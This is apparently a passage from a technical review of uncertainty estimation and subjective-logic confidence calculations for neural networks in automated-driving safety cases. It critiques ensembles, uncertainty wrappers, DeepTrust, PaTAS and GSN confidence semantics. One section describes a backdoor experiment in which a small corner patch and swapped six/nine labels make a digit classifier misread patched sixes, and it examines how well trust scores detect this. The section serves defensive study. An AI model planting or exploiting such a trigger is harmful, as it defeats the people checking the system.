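The credal wrapper was best at recognising unfamiliar images. The ensemble had the highest scores for rejecting wrong answers, level with the credal wrapper on CIFAR-10, but its lead over a single ordinary network was small. Averaging ten networks makes the answers more accurate, which probably explains part of this lead, because higher accuracy raises the score even if the ranking by uncertainty is no better.

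Both evidential methods did worse than the single network on every measure, and on ImageNet the posterior network was barely better than chance at recognising unfamiliar images. The settings may have contributed. On CIFAR-10, the evidential network's penalty had a final weight of 1, far above the 0.0001 that worked best in the detection tests by Shen and colleagues.

Using more networks does not guarantee a better result. An ensemble whose ten members shared everything except the last layer took less compute than a full ensemble, but its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.498, no better than chance. Deep deterministic uncertainty, which needs only one pass, measures how densely the training data lie around an image in the network's internal representation. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.935, slightly above the full ensemble's.

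The measure of disagreement also matters. The credal wrapper uses the same ten networks as the ensemble and differs only in how it combines their predictions. When Hofman and colleagues replaced mutual information with a measure that is zero whenever all members favour the same class, the ensemble's AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 from the similar images of CIFAR-100 fell from 0.90 to 0.80.

None of these image tests covers familiar objects in fog or at night. The closest result comes from Hofman and colleagues, who gave a simulated stream of loan applications to an ensemble of ten decision trees that kept learning. Epistemic uncertainty rose briefly when the applicants suddenly changed from one group to another. A gradual change hardly affected it, so a safety case can't assume that epistemic uncertainty will rise noticeably when conditions change slowly.

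### From a score to an opinion

These scores have no absolute meaning, but developers can use one as an alarm and test how well it works. They choose a threshold on one labelled data set, then fix both the network and the threshold. They then count the failures among the outputs that the threshold accepts on a second set, which represents the conditions of use.

Suppose this second set contains 10,000 independent tests. The threshold rejects 800 outputs and accepts 9,200, of which 12 are wrong. For the claim that an accepted output is correct, the usual prior weight of 2 gives

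*b* = 9,188 ÷ 9,202 = 0.9985

*d* = 12 ÷ 9,202 = 0.0013

*u* = 2 ÷ 9,202 = 0.0002

With a base rate of 0.5, the projected probability of failure is 13 ÷ 9,202, or 0.14%, with a 95% interval of 0.08% to 0.23%. The probability that the network meets a requirement of at most 0.2% wrong among accepted outputs is about 92%. For a much stricter requirement, the test might contain no failures, and an assessor could use conservative Bayesian inference instead of the flat prior.

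The formula uses only the counts, so the same counts give the same opinion whether the score was vacuity, mutual information or a softmax score. Choosing the threshold on the same 10,000 tests would be misleading, because developers could tighten it until it excluded all 12 failures they had already seen.

The opinion covers only accepted outputs, so the safety case needs a separate argument about the other 8%. If the car slows down whenever the network rejects a sign, it will slow down at about one sign in 12, which may itself be dangerous. Suppose 48 of the 800 rejected outputs were wrong. The alarm then caught 48 of 60 failures, a diagnostic coverage of 80%, with a 95% interval from 68% to 88%. It also rejected 752 correct answers. The alarm reduced undetected failures from 0.6% to 0.12% of all outputs.

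### Uncertainty wrappers

*Uncertainty wrappers*, introduced by Kläs and Sembach (2019), bound the failure rate separately for each of several groups of inputs, whereas a single threshold gives one failure rate for all the inputs it accepts. The wrapper treats the network as a black box. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes a wrapper in which a *quality model* first measures conditions such as rain or dirt on the lens. A decision tree then sorts the inputs into groups with similar failure rates. Developers count the failures in each group on separate, representative data and calculate an upper bound on the failure rate at a chosen confidence level. The wrapper also estimates whether the car is outside its intended conditions, for instance from its GPS position.

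*Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, by Kläs and Jöckel, gives an example of a wrapper that bounds the network's failure probability at 99.99% confidence. For three situations in which the network reports a speed limit of 50, the upper bounds are 0.2%, 1.7% and 100%. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) explains that an uncertainty of 100% means not knowing at all whether a failure is present, so the last bound does not mean that the answer is wrong.

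Unlike *u* or mutual information, such a bound is an upper limit on a failure rate, and the amount of data it requires can be calculated. At 99.99% confidence, a bound of 0.2% requires about 4,600 calibration images in that group with no errors. At 95% confidence it requires about 1,500, but roughly one bound in 20 could then be too low.

The bound can change abruptly from one group to the next. For example, if the tree divides pedestrians at a distance of 15 metres, the bound can jump between 14.9 and 15.1 metres. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives on simulated pedestrian scenes. Averaging many trees gave the most promising results, but the estimates were harder to interpret and took longer to compute.

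The calibration images must also be independent, which is difficult to achieve with video. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) uses series of pictures taken as a car approached a sign, and sensibly keeps each series within a single data set. The calibration set has 392 series, each in 28 artificial variations of weather and picture quality, with ten pictures per variation, so it contains almost 110,000 pictures of only 392 signs. A bound on the error rate that treats every picture as an independent trial will be too low. At 99.99% confidence, 392 independent signs without error support no bound below 2.3%.

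The same dependence affects predictions that combine several frames. If each of ten frames has a failure probability of 10%, multiplying these probabilities gives a one in ten billion chance that all ten are wrong, but the same patch of dirt may cause all ten errors. Groß and colleagues instead give the decision tree additional information, such as how many earlier frames agree with the current answer, and estimate the failure rate from the calibration data. They report that this improved the uncertainty estimates.

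Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) found that wrappers gave the most reliable failure probabilities for single answers, and that combining them with conformal prediction gave the best sets of labels. Several of the wrappers' developers ran this comparison, so an independent test would be useful.

### Failures that the threshold accepts

The 12 accepted failures in the example are, by definition, errors for which the network's uncertainty was low. An ensemble may not help with these, because its members learn from the same labels and will all repeat a consistent labelling mistake. If the test labels contain the same mistake, the count will omit the resulting errors.

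The count also provides no evidence about conditions missing from the test, where rejecting an input depends on whether its score rises. At the ensemble's ImageNet AUROC of 0.82, a threshold that rejects 8% of familiar images would accept about 54% of unfamiliar ones, assuming both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal variance.

Suppose 1% of the signs on the road appear in a condition absent from the test, the threshold accepts 54% of these, and the network misreads a fifth of those it accepts. The undetected failures from this condition would be 0.11% of all signs, almost as many as the 0.12% found in the test. Checking the conditions of use, as the wrapper does with GPS, can exclude some of these cases, but only if developers thought of the condition and the car can detect it.

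## Passing trust in data and parameters through a network

Neither an ensemble nor a test can reveal a labelling mistake that is present in both the training and the test data. Some researchers therefore start with doubts about the data, attaching opinions to a network's inputs, labels and weights and using them to compute an opinion on its output. The calculation runs alongside the network and doesn't change its answers.

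### From opinions on data to an opinion on the network

Cheng, Nazarian and Bogdan (2020), in *There Is Hope After All*, describe an early system of this kind, DeepTrust. Whoever supplies the training data also supplies an opinion on it, while the weights and biases start out completely uncertain. An ordinary neuron multiplies each input by a weight, then adds up the products and a bias. DeepTrust does the same with opinions, using opinion multiplication for the products and averaging fusion for the sum:

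opinion on neuron = averaging fusion of the opinion on the bias and, for each input, (opinion on weight × opinion on input)

Multiplying opinions on two statements gives an opinion on whether both are true. Its projected probability is the product of the two original projected probabilities, and its disbelief is *d₁* + *d₂* − *d₁d₂*, which is never smaller than either original disbelief.

At the output layer, DeepTrust also uses the training record. It counts answers close enough to the label as successes and the rest as failures, forms an opinion from these counts, and multiplies it by the opinion on the label. It then averages over the output neurons to get an opinion on the whole network. The projected probability of that opinion is the network's "trustworthiness".

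Cheng and colleagues trained two networks on handwritten digits, one with 1,000 hidden neurons in a single layer and the other with 1,000 split between two layers. They changed some of the training labels at random and assigned complete uncertainty to the affected images.

| Damaged data | Accuracy, one layer | Trust, one layer | Accuracy, two layers | Trust, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0.78 | 91% | 0.68 |
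| 10% | 81% | 0.61 | 81% | 0.45 |
| 30% | 68% | 0.50 | 65% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 36% | 0.50 | 37% | 0.25 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the network with one hidden layer is more robust, although the accuracies are nearly the same. But trust stays at 0.50 or 0.25 while accuracy falls by almost half. These trust values look like products of the base rate of 0.5, with one more factor for the additional layer, so they probably depend more on the formula than on the networks.

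In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues assigned six different opinions to the same training data for a tiny network. Complete uncertainty led to more trust than an even split between belief and disbelief, even though both have a projected probability of 0.5. They infer that disbelief harms trust more than uncertainty does. Since the data and training were the same each time, this result reflects how the operators accumulate disbelief.

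DeepTrust was also applied to the 2016 US presidential election. A network trained on polls predicted a win for Hillary Clinton, and its prediction received a trust of 0.21. A network with more information about the voters predicted a win for Donald Trump and received 0.50. The calculation used the election result to assess both networks, so nobody could have calculated these trust values before the vote.

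### Trust nodes

Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025), in *PaTAS*, object that DeepTrust mixes fusion and multiplication without a clear explanation. Fusion combines several sources' opinions on one statement, whereas multiplication combines opinions on different statements. The paper's Parallel Trust Assessment System (PaTAS) instead places a *trust node* beside each neuron. The node uses trust discounting to weaken the opinion on each input according to the trust in its weight, as a person might discount a report according to their trust in the messenger. It then fuses the results.

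Herd and Burton multiply belief and disbelief by the belief in the source. PaTAS multiplies them by *P*, the projected probability of the opinion on the weight. A completely unknown weight has a *P* of 0.5, so PaTAS passes on half of the belief and disbelief, while Herd and Burton's rule would pass on none.

Ouattara and colleagues explain the method with a single neuron that estimates an apartment's rent as 10 × size + 100 × number of rooms. The opinions below are invented for illustration. If the size is fully trusted and its weight has a *P* of 0.9, the discounted opinion is (0.9, 0, 0.1). If the opinion on the number of rooms is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and its weight is completely unknown, the discounted opinion is (0.3, 0.1, 0.6). Averaging fusion combines the two discounted opinions into about (0.81, 0.01, 0.17).

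This calculation does not use the values 10 and 100. If the second weight were 0, the number of rooms would no longer affect the rent, but doubts about that number would still affect the trust in the estimate. Ouattara and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave a method that accounts for the size of weights to future work.

They also prove that completely uncertain inputs always produce a completely uncertain output, however good the network is. Fully trusted inputs never produce disbelief, because even a weight with full disbelief only turns the input's belief into uncertainty. An output opinion can therefore contain disbelief only if someone distrusts part of the input.

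### How training changes the trust in a weight

PaTAS starts with complete uncertainty about every weight and revises these opinions after each batch of training images. It uses the gradients, which determine how much training corrects each weight:

1. For each neuron, it counts the incoming weights whose gradients are smaller than a threshold *ε* as positive evidence and the others as negative evidence. With 700 small gradients and 84 large ones, the opinion is about (0.891, 0.107, 0.003).
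2. It uses conditional deduction to take account of the trust in the batch's labels. Very large gradients lead to full disbelief if the labels are trusted, but only to (0, 0.5, 0.5) if the labels are completely uncertain.
3. It combines the result with each weight's previous opinion by averaging fusion.
4. It takes the lower belief and the higher disbelief from the opinions on the input and the labels, and multiplies the weight's opinion by this cautious combination.

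The reasoning is that reliable data do not support a weight's current value if they keep forcing large corrections to it. But a gradient is the neuron's error multiplied by the input, so a pixel that is always zero produces a zero gradient however large the error is. Every batch would then count as positive evidence for that pixel's weight without having tested it. Ouattara and colleagues call gradients a proxy and do not claim to measure the reliability of individual weights.

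The trust score also depends on the threshold *ε*. On a breast-cancer data set with 30 measurements per sample, trust in a network trained on clean data was 0.88 with *ε* = 0.1 and 0.62 with *ε* = 0.01. On handwritten digits, it was 0.989 for every *ε* tested from 0.05 to 1. This constant score is less reassuring than it seems, because it suggests that hardly any gradients exceeded 0.05, in which case PaTAS recorded almost no negative evidence in that range.

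On the cancer data, the trust a network received depended heavily on the opinions the researchers entered. One network trained on noisy data received a trust of 0.28 when they entered complete uncertainty for the features and labels, and 0.11 when they entered (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). Both entries have a projected probability of 0.5, and the network's test accuracy was 85% in both cases. Another network, trained on noisy features but correct labels, reached 96% accuracy but received a trust of only 0.32.

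### Poisoned and mislabelled training data

To assess a single answer, PaTAS keeps only the trust nodes of the neurons that the image activates and passes the opinions on the pixels through those nodes. Ouattara and colleagues tested this *inference-path trust assessment* on a network with a hidden fault. They added a small patch to the corner of a third of the training images of digits and swapped the labels of the sixes and nines among them. The network learned to read sixes correctly unless they had the patch.

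During training, the researchers assigned distrust to the patch and the wrong labels. The table shows averages over ten training runs with a 4 × 4 pixel patch, on the assumption that inputs are fully trusted when the network is in use.

| Image | Correct answers | Trust | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 3 | 98.0% | 0.884 | 0.116 |
| Clean 6 | 97.6% | 0.503 | 0.497 |
| 6 with patch | 1.0% | 0.503 | 0.497 |

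The low trust for sixes reveals a problem that accuracy on clean images would not show. But PaTAS did not detect the poisoning itself, because the researchers had specified which labels were wrong. It also gives the same trust to clean sixes, which the network nearly always classifies correctly, and to patched sixes, which the network nearly always misclassifies. Distrusting the patch when assessing the image lowers the trust only to 0.493 and adds a disbelief of 0.011.

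Ouattara and colleagues then replaced the supplied opinions on the pixels with estimates based on how well each pixel fits the training data. Estimates made from clean training images separated clean images from patched ones perfectly, but when the researchers used the poisoned training set instead, the AUROC fell to 0.73 for one digit and 0.67 for the other. Because the estimates concern only pixels, they can't reveal a wrong label on an ordinary image.

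Another test changed some of the training labels without adding a patch. The last column shows how often the trained network confidently predicted a label different from the one in the training data.

| Wrong labels | Accuracy | Trust, uncertain labels | Trust, known error rate | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.9% | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 94.7% | 0.682 | 0.951 | 9.9% |
| 30% | 93.7% | 0.682 | 0.872 | 28.8% |
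| 50% | 82.8% | 0.681 | 0.805 | 46.1% |

Ouattara and colleagues describe the third column as a tripwire that detects wrong labels without test data. They say the value is constant at 0.68 because almost every batch contains a wrong label, even at an error rate of 10%.

The drop probably has a simpler explanation, which is that they used trusted labels for the clean network and uncertain labels for the others. In that case, much of the drop comes from the label opinion they entered. If the clean network's label opinion had been completely uncertain, step 4 of the update would have limited the projected trust in a weight to two thirds, and the network could not have reached 0.998. Trust falls gradually only in the fourth column, where they entered the true error rate.

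Simple disagreement, by contrast, comes close to the true error rate without being given that rate. Unlike PaTAS, it needs access to the training data at the time of the audit.

### Comparison with simpler scores

In their comparison with other methods, Ouattara and colleagues combine the trust with the softmax score. If *P* is the trust in the inference path multiplied by the trust in the input, *q* the softmax score of the chosen class and *K* the number of classes, the combined score is

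*P* · *q* + (1 − *P*) ÷ *K*

For images with the same *P*, the combined score ranks answers exactly as softmax does. On clean digits, both had an AUROC of 0.979 for separating right answers from wrong ones. On corrupted images, softmax did better (0.974 compared with 0.895) because the network still read most of them correctly. Adding path trust therefore did not improve error prediction in these tests, which also don't show how well path trust would rank errors without the softmax score.

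PaTAS did much better at recognising unusual images. The table gives the AUROC for telling corrupted digits from clean ones, pictures of clothing from digits, and digits from clothing. "Pixel fit" is the estimated input trust alone, and "nearest neighbours" measures the distance to training images in the network's internal representation.

| Score | Corrupted digits | Clothing, trained on digits | Digits, trained on clothing |
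|---|---|---|---|
| PaTAS, combined | 0.972 | 0.975 | 0.781 |
| PaTAS, inputs fully trusted | 0.639 | 0.896 | not tested |
| Pixel fit | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.481 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.588 | 0.994 | 0.973 |
| Softmax | 0.631 | 0.883 | 0.805 |
| Dropout | 0.621 | 0.936 | 0.834 |
| Evidential network | 0.547 | 0.883 | 0.767 |

As Ouattara and colleagues point out, almost all of the advantage comes from the pixel fit. Without it, PaTAS does about as well as softmax. Checking pixels one by one can also miss an image of entirely the wrong kind, because each pixel can still have a normal value. With a convolutional network, the combined score had an AUROC of only 0.20 at detecting digits in a clothing data set, so it tended to rate the unfamiliar digits as more trustworthy than the clothing.

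Pixel fit works for centred digits because many pixels have a narrow range of normal values, which is not true of photographs. On traffic signs, the AUROC for detecting corruption was 0.545, little better than chance, so the method is a poor choice for the highway pilot. The strongest evidence for passing trust through the network came from CIFAR-10, where the combined score reached 0.732, compared with 0.723 for pixel fit and 0.700 for softmax.

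The trust calculation multiplies the running time by 14.8 for a single image and by 3.7 for a batch of 512. For a car that must react to each camera image, the increase would be closer to 14.8 times, which is more than the increase from running an ensemble of ten networks.

### One opinion from calibration errors

Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Calibration Error in Neural Networks through Evidence-Based Theory*, form an opinion on a network without examining its weights or asking anyone about the data. For each class, they sort the network's scores into ten bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8. If a bin contains *n* scores, *t* of them for images that really belong to the class, and its midpoint is *m*, then

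positive evidence = *t*

negative evidence = |*t* − *n* · *m*|

A well-calibrated network that gives 100 scores between 0.7 and 0.8 should be right about 75 times. If a network is right only 70 times, the positive evidence is 70, the negative evidence is 5, and the opinion is about (0.91, 0.06, 0.03). Cumulative fusion combines the bins into an opinion on each class, and fusing the class opinions gives an opinion on the network.

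They tested the method before and after temperature scaling. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, trust fell to about 0.48 after 20 passes through the training data, as the network became overconfident. With temperature scaling, it stayed at about 0.7. Distrust was 0.58 without scaling and 0.4 with it. In both cases trust and distrust add up to more than 1, so they cannot belong to a single opinion. As with Herd and Burton's Brier-score opinion, the higher trust is in the network's scores, not its answers.

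For handwritten digits, the calibrated network received a trust of about 0.65 and a distrust of 0.35. A network that made no mistakes, giving the correct class a score of 1 and every other class 0, would do only slightly better, with a trust of 0.67 and a distrust of 0.33. With ten equally common classes and 10,000 images, each class has 1,000 scores of 1 and 9,000 scores of 0. The midpoints of their bins are 0.95 and 0.05, so the negative evidence is 50 + 450 = 500, compared with positive evidence of 1,000. Using the average score in each bin instead of the midpoint would remove this error.

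### Evidence that is not independent

Ouattara and colleagues chose cumulative fusion for the calibration opinions because it can combine any number of opinions in any order. But cumulative fusion assumes independent evidence, and every image contributes a score to all ten classes, so combining the classes counts the same images ten times. The scores for each image must also add up to 1, so an error in one class causes errors in others.

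Neurons are not independent either, because they receive the same pixels and training adjusts them together. PaTAS uses averaging fusion, which avoids treating them as independent sources of evidence. Ouattara and colleagues found that replacing it with cumulative or weighted fusion changed the trust by at most 0.002, but they tested this only in the step that revises the opinions about the weights, not in the fusion across neurons.

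Other parts of PaTAS still count related evidence repeatedly. The opinion on the labels enters each update twice, through deduction in step 2 and multiplication in step 4, and the same labels are reused in every pass through the training data. The pixel fit gives a typical pixel 50 imaginary observations and adds these counts across pixels as if neighbouring pixels were independent. A single image of 784 such pixels would then supply 39,200 observations, giving an uncertainty of 0.00005.

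## Combining opinions in a safety argument

An opinion about recall supports only one small claim in a safety case. The top claim might be that the highway pilot returns control before road works with acceptable risk. To judge that claim, developers have to combine the opinion about recall with others about the camera, the backup systems and the conditions of use. The result depends on both the opinions and the rules used to combine them.

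### Goal Structuring Notation

Many developers draw their safety argument as a diagram in *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN). A *goal* is a claim to be justified, and a *solution* is an item of evidence that supports a goal directly. A *strategy* is a way of breaking a goal into subgoals, and an *assumption* is a condition that the developers take as true. Arrows connect each goal to whatever supports it. For the highway pilot, "the network does not miss construction signs" would be a goal, the measured recall of 98% would be a solution, and "the camera is working" would be an assumption.

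The diagram shows which items support which goals, but it contains no rule for computing confidence in the top goal. Herd and colleagues list the questions left to expert judgement: whether a goal needs all its subgoals or only one, how an assumption affects the goals it is attached to, how to treat conflicting evidence, and whether two items of support depend on each other. Assessors who answer these questions differently can reach different conclusions from the same diagram.

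In May 2026, Herd and colleagues published a semantics that fills this gap. It assigns an opinion to every goal, solution and assumption, and treats every arrow as a calculation with opinions.

### Warrants and conditional deduction

Even perfect evidence may not establish the goal it supports. A recall of 98% on photographs could be entirely correct and still say little about how often a moving car misses a sign. Herd and colleagues therefore attach a *warrant* to each arrow, which consists of two conditional opinions. One is about the conclusion *C* if the premise *P* is true, and the other is about *C* if *P* is false. Conditional deduction then gives

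opinion on *C* = *b* of *P* × (opinion on *C* if *P* is true) + *d* of *P* × (opinion on *C* if *P* is false) + *u* of *P* × (opinion on *C* if nothing is known about *P*)

The developers don't have to supply the last of these opinions. They can derive it from the warrant and the base rate of *P* by taking the most uncertain opinion consistent with both.

In their example, Herd and colleagues use the same warrant for every arrow. If the premise is true, the opinion on the conclusion is (0.95, 0, 0.05). If the premise is false, the opinion is (0, 1, 0), meaning the conclusion is certainly false. With this warrant, a completely uncertain premise gives a completely uncertain conclusion. In general, the conclusion receives 95% of the premise's belief and all of its disbelief, and the rest is uncertainty.

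The opinion (0, 1, 0) is deliberately strict, because a faulty test report means only that nobody has shown the hazard is gone, not that it is still present. Herd and colleagues recommend a cautious opinion with high disbelief when there is little data on what happens if the premise is false.

### Operators for several subgoals

A goal with several subgoals needs one more step before the warrant. If it requires all of them, Herd and colleagues use *multiplication*, the operator for "and" that DeepTrust also uses. For two opinions with base rates of 0.5,

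*b* = *b₁b₂* + (*b₁u₂* + *u₁b₂*) ÷ 3

*d* = *d₁* + *d₂* − *d₁d₂*

If any one subgoal is enough, they use *co-multiplication*, the counterpart of "or":

*b* = *b₁* + *b₂* − *b₁b₂*

*d* = *d₁d₂* + (*d₁u₂* + *u₁d₂*) ÷ 3

For both "and" and "or", the uncertainty is what remains after subtracting belief and disbelief from 1. The fractions make the projected probability the same as it would be for independent events. The base rate of the result is 0.25 for "and" and 0.75 for "or".

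If several pieces of evidence concern the same claim, such as two test campaigns for one network, developers combine the opinions using cumulative or averaging fusion, or weighted fusion if some sources deserve more confidence than others.

### A worked argument

In the example, the top goal G1 requires both G2 and G3. G2 says that a hazard has been mitigated, and two subgoals, G4 and G5, provide separate support for it. G3 holds if either of two mitigation measures works, which are the subjects of G6 and G7. Three items of evidence support G4, G6 and G7. G5 has no evidence, so its opinion is completely uncertain and fusing it with G4 changes nothing. (A summary table in the paper swaps the labels of two strategies, S2 and S3, so that fusion appears to belong to G3. The calculation follows the text.)

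The table gives the published opinions for three imperfect items of evidence.

| Goal | Support | Operator before the warrant | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| G4 | evidence (0.9, 0, 0.1) | none | (0.86, 0.00, 0.14) |
| G6 | evidence (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | none | (0.76, 0.10, 0.14) |
| G7 | evidence (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | none | (0.57, 0.30, 0.13) |
| G2 | G4, G5 | cumulative fusion | (0.82, 0.00, 0.18) |
| G3 | G6 or G7 | co-multiplication | (0.85, 0.05, 0.10) |
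| G1 | G2 and G3 | multiplication | (0.74, 0.05, 0.21) |

For G3, co-multiplication gives a belief of 0.76 + 0.57 − 0.76 × 0.57, or 0.90, and the warrant reduces it to 0.85. The evidence for G7 is poor, but it still raises the belief in G3 because only one of the measures has to work.

For G1, multiplication gives

*b* = 0.82 × 0.85 + (0.82 × 0.10 + 0.18 × 0.85) ÷ 3 = 0.775

The disbelief is 0.05 and the uncertainty is 0.175. The last warrant multiplies the belief by 0.95, reducing it to 0.74, and the uncertainty rises to 0.21.

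Herd and colleagues also ran the example with full belief in all three items of evidence. The belief in the top goal was still only 0.86, with an uncertainty of 0.14 that came entirely from the warrants. Evidence for G2 passes through three warrants to reach the top goal, which reduces the belief to 0.95³, or about 0.86. The other branch makes hardly any difference in this example.

The warrants therefore matter at least as much as the evidence, but their values in this example are assumed. With perfect evidence, lowering the belief in each warrant from 0.95 to 0.9 would reduce the top belief from 0.86 to 0.73, while raising it to 0.99 would increase the top belief to 0.97. The six arrows in this small argument require 12 conditional opinions, and Herd and colleagues acknowledge that eliciting them is a practical challenge. They suggest using counts where data exist and expert judgement on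 a fixed verbal scale elsewhere.

Belief also falls as the argument gets deeper, and only 60% of the original belief remains after a chain of ten such warrants. Developers who break their reasoning into small steps that reviewers can check would therefore get a lower figure than developers who jump from the evidence to the conclusion. To avoid this, they would have to assign higher belief to the warrants for smaller steps, which seems justified but requires discipline.

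### Belief that no evidence supports

Multiplication has an awkward property for safety arguments. Suppose G2 is certainly true and nobody has examined G3 at all. G1 requires both, so there is no evidence that G1 holds. The formula nevertheless gives

*b* = 1 × 0 + (1 × 1 + 0 × 0) ÷ 3 = 0.33

The projected probability is 0.5, as expected from G3's base rate of 0.5. But the operator has turned part of that base rate into belief, which readers will take as evidence in favour. In Dempster-Shafer theory, the belief that two independent claims are both true is *b₁b₂*, which is zero here.

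The worked example has a milder version of this problem, since 0.078 of the 0.775 belief in G1 before the last warrant comes from the fraction. A cautious assessor could report the product *b₁b₂* alongside the opinion, or refuse to combine subgoals until each has some evidence.

### The safety contract as a deduction

Assumptions need a separate rule because they limit a goal's claim. Herd and colleagues let developers keep the goal conditional, as in "G1, provided that the camera works", and carry the condition up to the top of the argument. Alternatively, developers can form an opinion about the assumption and use conditional deduction to remove the condition. In the worked example, if the opinion on the assumption is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and G1 is certainly false when the assumption fails, the belief in G1 falls from 0.74 to about 0.45.

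The same operation connects the diagram to the safety contract, under which the guarantee must hold whenever the assumptions do. In their 2024 paper on contracts, Herd and colleagues derive the top of the argument directly from conditional deduction. A *sufficiency claim* is the claim that the system meets its guarantee if the assumptions hold. A *resilience claim* is the claim that the system meets its guarantee even if the assumptions fail, for instance because a monitor detects the failure and switches the function off.

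They relate the two claims to ISO 21448, a car-safety standard for hazards caused by the limits of a correctly functioning system. The standard distinguishes known from unknown conditions and safe from unsafe behaviour. The projected probability of the sufficiency claim represents known safe scenarios, and one minus that probability represents known unsafe ones. The resilience claim does the same for unknown scenarios. The comparison is loose because developers can foresee some violations of the contract's assumptions, such as a dirty camera, so these conditions are not really unknown.

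A consistency requirement in subjective logic probably explains why the traffic-sign example in that paper implied a base rate and projected probability of 0.98 for the guarantee. A conclusion's base rate must equal the average of its projected probabilities when the premise is true and when it is false, weighted by the premise's base rate. If nothing is known about the guarantee when the assumptions fail, its projected probability in that case is its base rate, which is the unknown in the equation. The base rate must then equal the guarantee's projected probability when the assumptions hold, about 0.98.

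In effect, the calculation assumes that a car with a failed camera detects construction signs as well as one with a working camera. The stricter warrant from the 2026 example avoids this by treating the guarantee as certainly violated whenever the assumptions fail. The guarantee's projected probability is then 0.911 × 0.979, or 0.89, so the failure probability is 11% instead of 2%. To claim the 2% figure, developers would need evidence that the monitor works.

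### Defeaters

So far the argument contains only support, but it can also include defeaters, or reasons for doubt. Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, gives the example of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The accident report found that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" had fatally undermined its safety case. The people preparing the safety case had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. Looking for defeaters is meant to counteract this kind of confirmation bias.

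Diemert describes three kinds, following earlier work by John Goodenough and colleagues. They differ in what they attack, as examples from the highway pilot show:

- A *rebutting* defeater attacks the claim: "The car missed three construction signs during a trial at dusk."
- An *undermining* defeater attacks the evidence: "Some of the test labels are wrong."
- An *undercutting* defeater attacks the inference: "Recall on single photographs does not show how often a car misses a sign on a drive."

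The terms come from philosophy, where John Pollock defined a rebutting defeater as a reason for denying the conclusion that another reason supports. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which proposes a stricter way of writing safety cases, uses "undercutting" more broadly, to cover any situation where the evidence does not justify the required confidence.

These two kinds of doubt should change an opinion in different ways. Three missed signs are evidence that the claim is false, so they should increase disbelief. Wrong labels show that the developers know less than they thought, which should increase uncertainty. The challenge operators that Herd and colleagues introduced in 2025 allow for both effects. The *refuting challenger*, which Herd and Heinemann use to penalize violations, increases disbelief. The *skeptical challenger* appears to move belief to uncertainty.

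Suppose, for example, that a defeater is credible enough to remove half the belief from a claim with the opinion (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Moving that half to disbelief gives (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and lowers the projected probability from 0.85 to 0.45. Moving it to uncertainty gives (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) and a projected probability of 0.65. More testing may restore belief that was moved to uncertainty, but if it was moved to disbelief, the developers probably have to change the system.

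*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) makes a similar distinction without numbers. A claim becomes unsupported if investigation confirms an *exploratory* defeater, which raises a doubt, and false if it confirms an *exact* defeater. An unsupported claim makes every claim above it unsupported, so one confirmed doubt blocks the whole argument. In a calculation with opinions, the same doubt might raise the uncertainty at the top by a few hundredths. The numerical result is more informative if the developers have judged the size of the doubt correctly, but it is much easier to overlook.

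It is less obvious what should happen when developers answer a defeater, for example by having someone check every test label. Diemert identifies three interpretations:

- In the *eliminative* interpretation, answering a doubt increases belief in the claim, much as a hypothesis gains credit for surviving a test.
- In the *deductive* interpretation, it only restores the belief that the doubt had removed.
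- In the *strict* interpretation, a claim with any unanswered doubt is defeated, however much other support it has.

Diemert notes that the eliminative interpretation can produce full belief in a claim that has no direct evidence. Developers who use it must therefore check that positive support exists. The deductive interpretation seems safer for neural networks, because a developer can think of many doubts that are easy to answer, and answering them shows little about doubts that nobody has raised.

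### Earlier schemes

Attempts to calculate confidence in safety arguments began well before the work by Herd and colleagues, and several used Dempster-Shafer theory. Lukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski were the first to do so, according to Diemert. They asked people to assess short arguments to find out what numbers matched verbal ratings such as "high confidence", and the steps on the resulting scale were unequal. Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues adapted the approach to GSN and rated how sufficient each item of evidence was. Rui Wang and colleagues distinguished whether evidence is trustworthy from whether it is appropriate for the claim, and applied their method to railway signalling.

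Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, published formulas that make the comparison with subjective logic easy. Let *g* be the confidence in a claim, and let *p* and *q* be the confidence in the links from B and C to A. If B and C support A independently,

*g*(A) = *p* · *g*(B) + *q* · *g*(C) − *p* · *q* · *g*(B) · *g*(C)

With link values of 0.95 and confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, the result is 0.90, the same belief that co-multiplication gave for G3 before its last warrant. Guiochet and colleagues assume that the evidence cannot count against a claim, so disbelief is always zero. Their scheme therefore cannot represent the disbelief of 0.3 in the evidence for G7, or distinguish a measure that failed a test from one that nobody tested.

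Guiochet and colleagues designed a softened version of "and" for subgoals that a claim needs together, after trying several versions in simulation. When its parameters *p* and *q* are both 1, it multiplies the confidences in the subgoals. When both are 0.5 and one subgoal has full confidence while the other has none, the claim still has a confidence of 0.25. That is reasonable if the subgoals are only partly necessary, but would be dangerous if either were a real requirement.

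In the more recent scheme by Idmessaoud and colleagues, the assessor rates how acceptable a claim is and how sure they are of that decision. The scheme also separates the effect of a true premise from that of a false one, as the two parts of a warrant do. In its hybrid argument type, each premise gives some support and the premises together give more. Simulation and road tests often support a claim in this way, and Herd and colleagues have no operator made for it. The newer scheme needs more parameters, because some arguments require values for each premise separately and for all the premises together.

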